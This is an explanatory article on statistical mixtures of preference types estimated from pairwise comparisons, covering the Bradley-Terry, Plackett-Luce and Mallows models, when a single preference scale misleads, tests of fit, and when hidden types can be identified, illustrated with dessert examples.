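# Estimating mixtures of preference types from pairwise comparisons

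## What does it mean to fit preference types to pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison is one person's answer to a question like "do you prefer this item to that one?" Market researchers, psychologists and designers of recommender systems collect these answers because they are easy to give and avoid rating scales, which people use in different ways. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two viewers who score the same three films out of 10. One scores them 1, 4 and 7 and the other 7, 8 and 9, but both rank the films in the same order.

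A statistician can use pairwise comparisons to estimate one ranking for everyone. A mixture model instead treats the population as K hidden groups, or preference types, each with its own ranking or scores. Fitting the model means estimating what each type prefers and its share of the population (its mixing proportion). The fitted model then gives the probability that each respondent belongs to each type.

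### Noise and taste

Three friends are comparing three desserts: apple pie (A), brownie (B) and cheesecake (C). Two of them put A above B, and the third puts B above A. If they were asked which dessert contains more sugar, there is a correct order and somebody is wrong, but all three may be right if they were asked which one they would rather eat.

Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, make the same distinction using web pages and restaurants. People who search for the symptoms of norovirus should largely agree on which pages are informative, so it makes sense to treat their disagreements as noise around one true order. Friends choosing a restaurant differ in taste, so it is a mistake to look for a single "correct" ranking. Disagreement can also have both causes. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Mixed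 Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, model people who are inconsistent and also differ from one another, each with a personal blend of shared types.

The answers alone may not show why they are split. Suppose a hundred strangers each answer one question, A or B, and fifty choose each. Every one of them might be torn and would pick A half the time, or half might always pick A and the other half always B, or none might have a preference and they invent one because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that these three populations produce exactly the same data, so any test for telling two of them apart errs at least half the time on one of the two.

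Asking the same person again helps. Count A as +1 and B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues showed that

(chance that two different people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ / 2.

In the population of torn people, two strangers disagree with probability 0.5, and so do one person's two answers to the same question, so the gap is zero. With two firm camps, strangers still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so the gap is 0.5. For a case in between, suppose half the people pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. Strangers then disagree with probability 0.5, a person disagrees with themselves with probability 0.32, and the gap of 0.18 measures the lasting difference between people. Repeating questions cannot separate torn people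 from indifferent ones; the form needs a "no preference" option to do that. The formula also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent will inflate the gap, and because the paper used simulated data, it could not measure how often real respondents do this.

### Partial rankings, completions and distance

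Let m be the number of items and n the number of people. A full set of comparisons has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for twenty items. Hardly anyone will answer that many, so most people give only a few answers. Transitivity can add a few more, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person's *partial ranking* is the set of comparisons they have given and all those that follow by transitivity. A *completion* is a full ranking of all m items that agrees with the partial ranking.

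With the three desserts, the single answer "A over B" has three completions: ABC, ACB and CAB. *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (Lu, 2015) gives a slightly larger example, with five items and the two answers "A over B" and "C over B". B must come last among A, B and C, so 40 of the 120 possible rankings are completions. The order of A and C remains open, so this partial ranking is neither a list of favourites nor a ranking of some subset of the items. Many earlier methods could handle only those two forms.

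Most of the more structured forms of preference data can be reduced to pairwise comparisons. A person who lists their top k of m items in order has in effect given m − 1 comparisons, of which k − 1 order the list and m − k place its last item above each item left out. A star rating places each item above all those with fewer stars and leaves ties undecided. Lu and Boutilier point out an exception. If a person says only which item they rank third, no set of pairwise comparisons can express that answer.

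Statisticians often measure how far apart two rankings are with the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of item pairs that the rankings order differently. ABC differs from ACB on one pair, from CAB on two, and from CBA on all three.

### Three models of choice

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives every item a positive score s. Item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

If the pie has score 4, the brownie 2 and the cheesecake 1, then the pie beats the brownie with probability 4/6, or about 0.67. The brownie beats the cheesecake with the same probability, and the pie beats the cheesecake with probability 0.8. Only the ratios of the scores matter, so doubling all three scores doesn't change these probabilities.

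Under this formula, odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the model can be derived from this rule. The rule also reduces the number of parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that m items need only m − 1 free parameters, while a separate probability for every pair would need m(m − 1)/2. For ten items, that is 9 parameters instead of 45.

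The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the same scores to full rankings. A person picks a favourite from all the items, with probabilities proportional to the scores, then picks the best of those that remain, and so on down the list:

P(ABC) = [s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C)] × [s_B / (s_B + s_C)] = 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.381.

Fitting preference types to pairwise comparisons rests on Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, if the odds of choosing a pie over a brownie are 4 to 2, they stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Critics find this too strict, because a second, almost identical brownie should take customers mostly from the first brownie, but under the axiom it takes the same proportion of customers from the pie.

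The *Mallows model* does without scores. It has a reference ranking σ and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a ranking r shrinks by a factor φ for each pair on which r departs from the reference:

P(r) = φ^d(r, σ) / Z,

where d is the Kendall tau distance and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For m items, Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)). Near φ = 0 everyone holds the reference ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

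For three desserts, with reference ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, Z = 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The reference ranking has probability 1/2.625, or about 0.381, and each pair that a ranking reverses halves its probability. The table compares these probabilities with those from the Plackett-Luce model with scores 4, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | Kendall tau distance from ABC | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Plackett-Luce, scores 4, 2, 1 |
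|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The two columns differ only in the rankings that put the brownie first. In those rankings, the pie is favored over the cheesecake for second place by 4 to 1 under the Plackett-Luce model. The odds are 2 to 1 under the Mallows model, because each reversed pair lowers a ranking's probability by the same factor, wherever the pair occurs in the ranking.

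Mallows explained his model with an error-prone judge who compares every pair, gets each one wrong with the same probability p below one half, and starts over whenever the judgments form a cycle. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = 0.5 means the judge gets one pair in three wrong. Here the rankings are noisy versions of a true order. The same formula can also describe a group of people with similar but not identical tastes, which is how the mixtures below use it.

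Machine learning researchers adopted these models from statistics and psychometrics. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry formula for chess in the late 1920s, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Luce's axiom dates from 1959 and Plackett's paper from 1975. Mallows published his model in 1957, but Condorcet had studied the same kind of fallible judge in 1785. Murphy and Martin proposed one of the first algorithms for mixtures of Mallows models in 2003.

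### Several types, and one person's answers

In a mixture, type t has mixing proportion πₜ and its own parameters: a set of scores, or a reference ranking and a dispersion. Suppose one person has given a set of answers v. Nobody has observed that person's type, so the probability of the answers is an average over the types:

P(v) = π₁ P(v | type 1) + … + π_K P(v | type K).

This is the mixture likelihood for one person. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these likelihoods over all n people. Fitting usually means searching for the parameters that maximize this product, most often with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden types and refitting the parameters.

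The formula for P(v | type t) depends on the model. In a Bradley-Terry mixture, the answers are independent once the type is fixed, so their probabilities multiply. In the Mallows mixture of Lu and Boutilier, each person first draws a full ranking from their type's distribution and then answers every question from it, so the probability of the answers is the total probability of all rankings consistent with them. For "A over B" under the Mallows column above, that is 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.095, or 0.667.

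Bayes' rule turns the same quantities into a probability of type membership:

P(type t | v) = πₜ P(v | type t) / P(v).

In this example, 30% of diners are type 1, who tend towards the ranking ABC, and 70% are type 2, who tend towards CBA. In the Mallows version, both types have φ = 0.5. In the Bradley-Terry version, the scores for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1 for type 1, and 1, 2 and 4 for type 2. A new diner answers three questions in turn.

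| Answers so far | Probability of type 1, Mallows | Probability of type 1, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A over B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A over B, B over C | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The first answer is twice as likely from type 1 as from type 2, which is not quite enough to overcome type 2's larger share. In the Mallows mixture, the first two answers, "A over B" and "B over C", leave only one possible ranking, ABC, which is eight times as likely under type 1 as under type 2. In the Bradley-Terry mixture, each of these answers doubles the odds of type 1, so together they multiply the odds by four. The third answer adds nothing in the Mallows mixture because the first two already imply it. In the Bradley-Terry mixture, it counts as new evidence and multiplies the odds by another factor of four.

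Had the diner said "C over A" instead, the answers would form a circle. The Mallows mixture gives such answers probability zero under every type, and Lu and Boutilier assume nobody answers this way. In the Bradley-Terry mixture the circle is possible, and in this example it is equally likely under both types, so the diner's chance of being type 1 returns to 30%.

Real respondents sometimes contradict themselves. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) accounts for this by adding an error rate ε, the chance that any one answer goes against the person's own ranking. When ε is zero, all of a person's answers are consistent. The reference rankings describe differences between types, φ describes how much people within a type differ from one another, and ε describes errors in individual answers. A Bradley-Terry mixture has no separate parameter for differences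 between people of the same type, so it treats all variation within a type as noise in individual answers.

Lu and Boutilier's model also assumes that the pairs a person reveals are chosen at random, independently of the person's ranking. If so, the missing pairs can be ignored when estimating the types. Lu and Boutilier call this assumption "not always realistic". A survey that assigns pairs at random satisfies it, but data from shops and film sites often will not, because people tend to try what they expect to like.

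### Anonymous answers and grouped answers

Computing the likelihood above requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Data that include this information are *grouped*. In *anonymous* data, comparisons are not linked to people, so two comparisons may come from people of different types.

In a tasting study by Courcoux and Séménou (1997), *Une méthode de segmentation pour l'analyse de données*, sixty consumers tasted seven cocktails that varied in their proportions of mango juice, lemon juice and blackcurrant syrup. Each person compared eight of the 21 possible pairs over two sessions, giving 480 answers. A Bradley-Terry mixture fitted to these answers had three types, with mixing proportions of 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19. People of the first type liked drinks with little lemon, and those of the third liked mango. The second type distinguished less sharply between the drinks and seemed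 to prefer little mango. Courcoux and Séménou chose three types by comparing the improvement in fit with what simulated data would produce by chance. The third type's profile deserves less confidence than the other two because it is based on only about eleven people, and eight answers from each is little data for estimating seven scores.

If the organisers had thrown away the names, only the share of votes for each drink in each pair would have remained. For a single anonymous comparison the Bradley-Terry mixture becomes

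P(i beats j) = π₁ × [type 1's probability that i beats j] + … + π_K × [type K's probability that i beats j].

If the two types in the Bradley-Terry dessert example are equally common, the population splits evenly between the pie and the brownie, because type 1 picks the pie two times in three and type 2 one time in three. The other two pairs also split evenly, so the vote shares are the same as if every diner had tossed a coin. Even if one type were more common, the three vote shares couldn't determine the five unknowns (two free scores for each type and the mixing proportion). However, Zhang and colleagues proved that anonymous data on five or more items do determine two Bradley-Terry types in all but exceptional cases.

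Two answers from each diner can distinguish the mixture from a population of coin-tossers. A quarter of coin-tossers would choose the pie over both the brownie and the cheesecake. In the equal mixture of two types, 30% would, because people who favour the pie in one comparison tend to favour it in the other. It would take about three hundred diners to tell 30% from 25% with reasonable confidence. Even then, the excess would show only that people differ in some lasting way. If each diner had their own ranking, drawn at random from all six, there would be no types to find, yet the pie would still win both comparisons a third of the time.

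## When does fitting a single preference scale fail?

Suppose a survey collects 30 answers about each pair of three desserts. The pie beats the brownie 20 times and the cheesecake 24 times, and the brownie beats the cheesecake 20 times. The simplest analysis ignores preference types and fits one Bradley-Terry model to all 90 answers. This can fail because there are too few answers or because the respondents have different tastes. Asking more people solves only the first problem.

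### Matching wins to expected wins

*Maximum likelihood* chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times item i beat item j, it maximizes

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ log [sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of items. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe what holds at the maximum: each item's actual number of wins equals the number that the model expects. The pie won 44 comparisons. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the model expects it to win 30 × 2/3 + 30 × 4/5, which is also 44. The totals for the brownie (30) and the cheesecake (16) match too, so these scores are the estimate.

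There is usually no formula that gives the scores directly. Zermelo's method starts from any positive scores and repeatedly replaces each one:

new sᵢ = (wins of item i) / Σⱼ [cᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)],

where cᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Starting from three equal scores of 1, the first step gives 1.47, 1 and 0.53, and later steps approach the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the formula to reach the same answer faster. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Newman's version took about 12 steps and Zermelo's more than 1,200. Both reach the best scores from any starting point, provided that best scores exist.

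### When an item never loses

If the survey collects only three answers per pair, the pie might win all six of its comparisons while the brownie beats the cheesecake two times out of three. With the brownie's score fixed at 2 and the cheesecake's at 1, the probability of the pie's six wins is 0.15 if its score is 4, 0.80 if it is 40 and 0.98 if it is 400. A higher score always fits better, so the pie's score has no finite estimate.

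Zermelo, and later Ford, proved that finite estimates exist exactly when the graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison is *strongly connected*. This means that the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. Equivalently, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. The condition can fail even if every item has lost a comparison. If A and B trade wins with each other, and so do C and D, but A and B always beat C and D, then the estimated distance between the two pairs is infinite.

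Comparing every pair is therefore not enough. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition can be checked only after the results are collected. The condition tends to fail in small surveys. If the true scores are 4, 2 and 1, the estimate is infinite in about 27% of surveys with three answers per pair, but in only 0.4% of surveys with ten. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves in general that this risk falls to zero as the number of answers per pair grows.

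Even when a fitted score is infinite, the answers can still determine some of the probabilities. Butler and Whelan show how to separate these from the ones the answers leave undetermined. In the survey with three answers per pair, the fitted probability that the pie beats either of the other desserts is 1, but the fitted odds that the brownie beats the cheesecake are still 2 to 1. If nobody had compared the brownie with the cheesecake, any probability for that pair would fit equally well.

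### What a prior adds

A fitted probability of 1 is hard to believe after six answers. A *prior*, a distribution that describes which scores are plausible before anyone answers, keeps the estimates finite. The prior Newman uses is equivalent to adding an imaginary average dessert with score 1 and giving every real dessert one win and one loss against it. These comparisons connect every real dessert to the imaginary one in both directions, so the graph is strongly connected.

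With these imaginary comparisons, the pie's score is about 4.5, the brownie's 0.65 and the cheesecake's 0.41. The pie now beats the brownie with probability 0.87. The prior also shrinks estimates that were already finite, so the brownie's probability of beating the cheesecake drops from 0.67 to 0.61.

The real answers show that the pie is ahead, but how far ahead depends largely on the prior. Under Newman's prior, an item's chance of beating the average one is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. More imaginary comparisons per item would shrink the pie's lead further. A common alternative is a *ridge penalty*, which subtracts a multiple of the squared log scores from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to assuming that log scores follow a normal distribution around zero, with a larger multiple giving a narrower distribution.

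*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) compares priors against four requirements. A prior should treat all items alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution, and give the same results for the remaining items when an item with no comparisons is dropped. The normal prior meets all four, and so does a family of priors that includes Newman's. A flat prior on the log scores is not a proper distribution, and its most probable scores are the maximum likelihood estimates, which can be infinite. Whelan required equal treatment of items because he was rating sports teams, and favouring one team in advance would be unfair. A market researcher with last year's results may have good reason to drop that requirement.

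### Seventy per cent against thirty

A prior can't help when the population is mixed. The reason is easier to see with *utilities*, the natural logarithms of the scores. If a person's utility for A exceeds their utility for B by a gap g, they choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The following population is adapted from an example in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025).

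| Group | Share of people | Utility gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Whole population | 100% | −0.2 (mean) | 52.6% |

Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to A's overall share of 52.6% gives a gap of about +0.10. The fitted scale therefore ranks A above B, although the mean gap across preference types favours B.

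This happens because the choice probability is an S-shaped function of the gap and flattens at both ends. People with a gap of −3 already choose B 95% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their answers. If their gap were −100, the mean gap would fall to −29.3, but A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues show that fitting a single scale gives less weight to people with firm preferences. When the differences between items are normally distributed, the fit is proportional to an average of people's utilities, with each person weighted by the average variance of their answers. Someone who chooses A with probability p gives answers with variance p(1 − p). This variance is 0.20 for the people who mildly prefer A and 0.05 for those who strongly prefer B.

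The wrong sign also depends on the lopsided split. Aouad and colleagues prove that if tastes are symmetric around their mean, most choices in each pair go to the item with the higher mean utility. For instance, if half the people have a gap of +1 and half a gap of −1.4, the mean is again −0.2, but A now wins only 46.4% of comparisons. The fitted gap of −0.14 has the right sign but is too close to zero.

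### Which answer is right?

Whether a single scale fails depends on what it is for. The single fit works for predicting what the next stranger will choose, because 52.6% is the correct forecast. But if the aim is to maximize average satisfaction, B is the better choice on these numbers.

A third aim is to follow the majority. The single fit does so here, where 70% of people prefer A, but it can also favour the option that most people like less. Suppose 60% of people have a gap of only +0.2 and the other 40% have a gap of −3. Most people prefer A, but the single fit favours B because A wins only 35% of the comparisons. A's supporters choose it little more than half the time. With more than two items, the single fit ranks them by the share of their comparisons that they win, if the survey draws both items of each pair independently from the same distribution. This is a version of the Borda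 count, a voting rule that awards an option points for every rival it beats. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and in the 70/30 example nobody has the fitted gap of +0.10.

Aouad and colleagues defend the average as a measure of social welfare, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Averaging treats one unit of utility as equally valuable for everyone, but the model infers utility only from how consistently people choose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that consistency can be a poor guide to importance. A diner with a nut allergy might choose pie over a brownie as consistently as they choose a nut-free dessert over one that would put them in hospital, and the model would assign both choices the same utility gap. Likewise, if the people who prefer B merely pay closer attention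 to the questions, a gap of −3 overstates how much they care.

A caterer who can serve both desserts doesn't have to choose between them. Knowing that there are two groups, and roughly how large each one is, helps the caterer more than knowing which dessert people prefer on average.

### Majorities that form a cycle

A single scale can reproduce the overall choice share between two items, but it may be unable to reproduce the pairwise shares among three. Suppose the population has three types of equal size, with the rankings pie > brownie > cheesecake, brownie > cheesecake > pie, and cheesecake > pie > brownie, and everyone answers according to their ranking. Two thirds of people then prefer the pie to the brownie, two thirds prefer the brownie to the cheesecake, and two thirds prefer the cheesecake to the pie. To match these majorities, a scale would have to score the pie above the brownie,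 the brownie above the cheesecake, and the cheesecake above the pie. No set of scores can do this, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

If the survey includes each pair equally often, each dessert wins half its comparisons. Maximum likelihood then gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Reversing everyone's ranking would reverse the cycle but produce the same fit. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the fit uses only the win totals, and that reversing one answer for each pair around a cycle leaves those totals unchanged because every item gains one win and loses one.

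Inconsistent answers make such a cycle much harder to detect. Suppose each type instead follows a Bradley-Terry model that gives scores of 4, 2 and 1 to its first, second and third choices. The pie then beats the brownie with probability 2/3 for two of the types and 1/5 for the third, which averages 51.1%. The cycle remains, but each majority is barely more than half.

### Testing a single scale

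Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. If 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the model predicts that about 69% choose A over C. The further the actual share is from 69%, the worse the model fits.

| Share choosing A over C | What it means |
|---|---|
| 69% | One Bradley-Terry scale fits exactly |
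| 80% | Bradley-Terry fails, but a single scale with a different curve from gaps to probabilities could fit |
| 55% | No such curve fits, but the order A, B, C still agrees with every majority |
| 40% | The majorities form a cycle, and no order agrees with all of them |

The 55% row violates *strong stochastic transitivity*. Fang and colleagues explain that in any model where the choice probability rises with the difference in scores, A's share against C must be at least as large as the larger of A's share against B and B's share against C, which is 60% here.

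*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that one set of Bradley-Terry scores fits three or more items exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the cycle of strict rankings, each term is log 2, so the sum is about 2.08. A survey that covers every pair of m items has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent loops to check. That is 36 for ten items, one for three and none for two, so a survey about A and B alone could never expose the 70/30 population.

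In real data the sums are never exactly zero, so a test has to allow for chance. The traditional test compares the actual wins in each pair with the fitted wins, squares each difference, divides it by its variance and adds up the results. If 30 different people answer about each pair and the cycle appears as three 20-to-10 results, the fitted split is 15 to 15. Each pair contributes 5² / 7.5, for a total of 10. If a single scale were correct, chance would produce a total this large about once in 600 surveys. The weaker cycle, with majorities of 51.1%, would take more than 5,000 answers per pair to detect four times out of five at the usual 5% level.

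This calculation relies on a large-sample approximation that is unreliable with only a few answers per pair. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test that works with few answers per pair if there are many items. When a survey covers every pair of m items r times, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mr). They suggest finding the cut-off for a real data set by permutation, repeatedly shuffling the data to see how large the test statistic gets by chance.

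A single preference scale can fit poorly even when there is only one type of person. Suppose people find three desserts equally good but choose whichever they taste first 60% of the time. If the organisers always serve the pie before the brownie, the brownie before the cheesecake and the cheesecake before the pie, they will find a cycle of 60% majorities even though everyone has the same tastes. Randomizing the order prevents this. A single scale can also fit well when people disagree. In the earlier mixture, half the diners lean towards ABC and half towards CBA, so every pair splits evenly and the mixture passes any test based on choice shares alone.

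### More answers, same error

If one scale describes the population, the estimate gets closer to it as more answers come in. Otherwise, the estimate still converges, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it approaches the scale whose probabilities are closest on average to the true choice shares. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, weighting each pair by how often the survey asks about it.

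The choice of questions can therefore decide the winner. In the population with three strict rankings, suppose the organisers never ask people to compare the pie with the cheesecake. The pie beats the brownie 2 to 1 and the brownie beats the cheesecake 2 to 1, so the scores of the pie, brownie and cheesecake approach 4, 2 and 1. The model fits every observed pair perfectly but predicts that the pie will beat the cheesecake 80% of the time, when it would actually win only a third of the time. If the organisers leave out the comparison between the pie and the brownie instead, the brownie comes first, and if they leave out the one between the brownie and the cheesecake, the cheesecake does. Adding more respondents would not fix this.

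In the 70/30 population, a survey of 100 people giving one answer each puts A ahead about two times in three, and a survey of 10,000 almost always does. It is impossible to tell from these answers that the mean favours B, because a population in which everyone has a gap of +0.10 would produce the same 52.6%. Gölz and colleagues prove more generally that, with one answer per person, even unlimited respondents are not always enough to identify the item with the highest average utility.

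It takes several answers from the same person to tell these populations apart. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study surveys that ask each person the same question d times. The obvious approach is to estimate every person's gap and take the average, but someone who picks A every time has an infinite estimate, just like the unbeaten pie. One of their solutions replaces the estimate for a person who picks A on W occasions with

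(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where a bracket counts as zero if W or d − W is zero. In the 70/30 population, the average of these values still favours A, however many people take part, when each person answers up to seven times. From eight answers onwards it favours B. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in mean utility that the survey must detect. Like the earlier formula for repeated questions, this result assumes that a person's answers are independent, and few data sets have so many answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each.

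## Can pairwise comparisons reveal the hidden types at all?

With enough respondents, anonymous comparisons give the exact share of people who choose each item in each pair, and nothing else. A mixture is *identifiable* if unlimited data leave only one possible set of scores and mixing proportions. Swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" changes nothing observable, so it doesn't count as a different solution.

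### Opposite types cancel out

In the earlier dessert example, half the diners had scores of 4, 2 and 1, the other half had 1, 2 and 4, and every pair split evenly. The same happens with any scores and any number of items if the two types are equally common and type 2's scores are the reciprocals of type 1's. When type 1 gives item i the score sᵢ, a person of type 2 chooses i over j with probability

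(1/sᵢ) / (1/sᵢ + 1/sⱼ) = sⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

This is the probability that a person of type 1 chooses j over i, so the two types' probabilities average to one half. The anonymous answers would look like fair coin tosses whether type 1's scores were 4, 2 and 1, or 400, 20 and 1, or all equal. Two equally common Mallows types with the same dispersion and opposite reference rankings also average to one half on every pair.

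*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) uses a variant of this example to prove that pairs alone are not always enough to identify the types. The cheesecake always has score 1. In the first population, half the people give both the pie and the brownie a score of 4, and the other half give both a score of 1/4. In the second, half give the pie 4 and the brownie 1/4, and the other half give the pie 1/4 and the brownie 4. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. But when people choose from all three desserts, 39% of the first population take the cheesecake, compared with 19% of the second.

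### Counting equations and unknowns

Each pair of items gives one equation, which sets the observed share of choices for one item equal to the mixture's probability of that choice. With m items, a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types has 2m − 1 unknowns, made up of m − 1 free scores for each type and one free mixing proportion. A mixture of three types has 3m − 1 unknowns.

| Items | Pair shares | Unknowns, two types | Unknowns, three types |
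|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four items, the six shares cannot determine the seven unknowns of a two-type mixture. Five items give enough equations for two types, but this does not guarantee that the shares determine the types, because some equations may follow from others, and even independent equations may have several solutions. If two equally common types have opposite preferences, every share is one half whatever their scores are. The shares then cannot reveal the scores however many items there are, even though twenty items give 190 equations for 39 unknowns.

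### Two types from five items

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on five or more items holds even when the mixing proportion is unknown. It shows that two Bradley-Terry types are *generically identifiable* from anonymous comparisons, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Such a set can be infinite, but a randomly placed point will almost surely miss it, as it would miss a line drawn on a sheet of paper. For five items, the parameter space has nine dimensions, and the cases where the two types are opposite and equally common form a set with only four.

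The proof turns the equations for the shares into polynomials by multiplying out the denominators. These polynomials always have at least two solutions, which are the true parameters and the same parameters with the type labels swapped. Zhang and colleagues then proved that if almost every system in a family of polynomial systems has at least two solutions, and one suitable system has exactly two, then almost every system in the family has exactly two.

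They therefore needed to check only one case. They gave one type the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gave the other 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2, and set the first type's share to 0.3. Using Magma, a computer algebra program, they confirmed that the resulting system has only the two expected solutions.

The case has to be "suitable" because solutions can disappear at special values. The equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has only the solution x = 0 when t = 0, but for every other t it also has the solution x = 1/t. This second solution goes to infinity as t approaches zero, so checking only t = 0 would give the wrong count. Zhang and colleagues ruled out such values with a Gröbner basis, a standard way of rewriting a polynomial system.

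The result extends to surveys with more items by induction. A sixth item adds two unknown scores and five equations. Once the scores of the first five items are known, the new equations can be rearranged into linear ones, which have a unique solution except on another set of measure zero.

The theorem covers exactly two types. By the count in the table, three types would need at least seven items, but Zhang and colleagues did not prove that seven are enough, and Fang and colleagues still described many such questions as open in 2026. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady, 2023) gives an example with three equally common types that cannot be identified from pairs even if each answer reveals the exact utility gap. The types' utilities for the pie and the brownie are (1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4) in the first population, and (2, 2), (1, 3)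 and (3, 4) in the second. All types agree on every other dessert. The gaps between the pie and the brownie are −1, 0 and −2 in the first population and 0, −2 and −1 in the second, so the same three gaps appear equally often in both. The same is true of every other pair. This example is exceptional because all three types must agree on every other dessert, so it leaves open whether three types are generically identifiable.

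Knowing the number of types also matters. Anonymous answers could not reveal the average utility in the earlier 70/30 population, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) holds that this is true of mixed populations in general. Zhang and colleagues can recover the scores, and hence the average, because they assume two types that each follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

### A theorem that seems to disagree

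Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved a negative result. Suppose people either list their top l₁ items in order or rank a set of l₂ items chosen for them. K Plackett-Luce types are not identifiable from these answers if

l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2K − 1.

For pairwise comparisons alone, l₁ = 0 and l₂ = 2. Their sum, 2, is below the limit of 3 for two types, so pairs don't identify two types however many items there are.

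The counterexample is a population in which people are indifferent among all desserts except the pie. Pairs without the pie always split evenly, so the pie's win rate is the only informative number. If it is 60%, half the people could be choosing the pie 80% of the time and the other half 40%, or the two rates could be 70% and 50%. Adding more desserts doesn't help, because the pie beats each new one 60% of the time too.

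The formula can be derived by counting in this special population. The unknowns are the pie's K scores and K − 1 free mixing proportions, for a total of 2K − 1. Rankings of l₂ items show how often the pie takes each position, which gives l₂ − 1 free numbers, and the top-l₁ lists add another l₁. The types cannot be identified if l₁ + l₂ − 1 is smaller than 2K − 1, which is Zhao and Xia's condition. Counting is enough here because having fewer equations than unknowns rules out a unique solution.

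The two theorems are compatible because Zhao and Xia require *strict* identifiability, meaning a unique solution for every possible set of parameters, so a single exception rules it out. Populations that care only about the pie form a set of measure zero, so they don't affect generic identifiability.

Generic identifiability can hold for many more types than strict identifiability. Fang and colleagues report that when people rank all m items, strict identifiability fails if the number of types, K, is at least (m + 1)/2. With six or more items, generic identifiability holds if K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the rounding down comes before the factorial. For ten items, strict identifiability fails with six or more types, but generic identifiability holds with up to 24.

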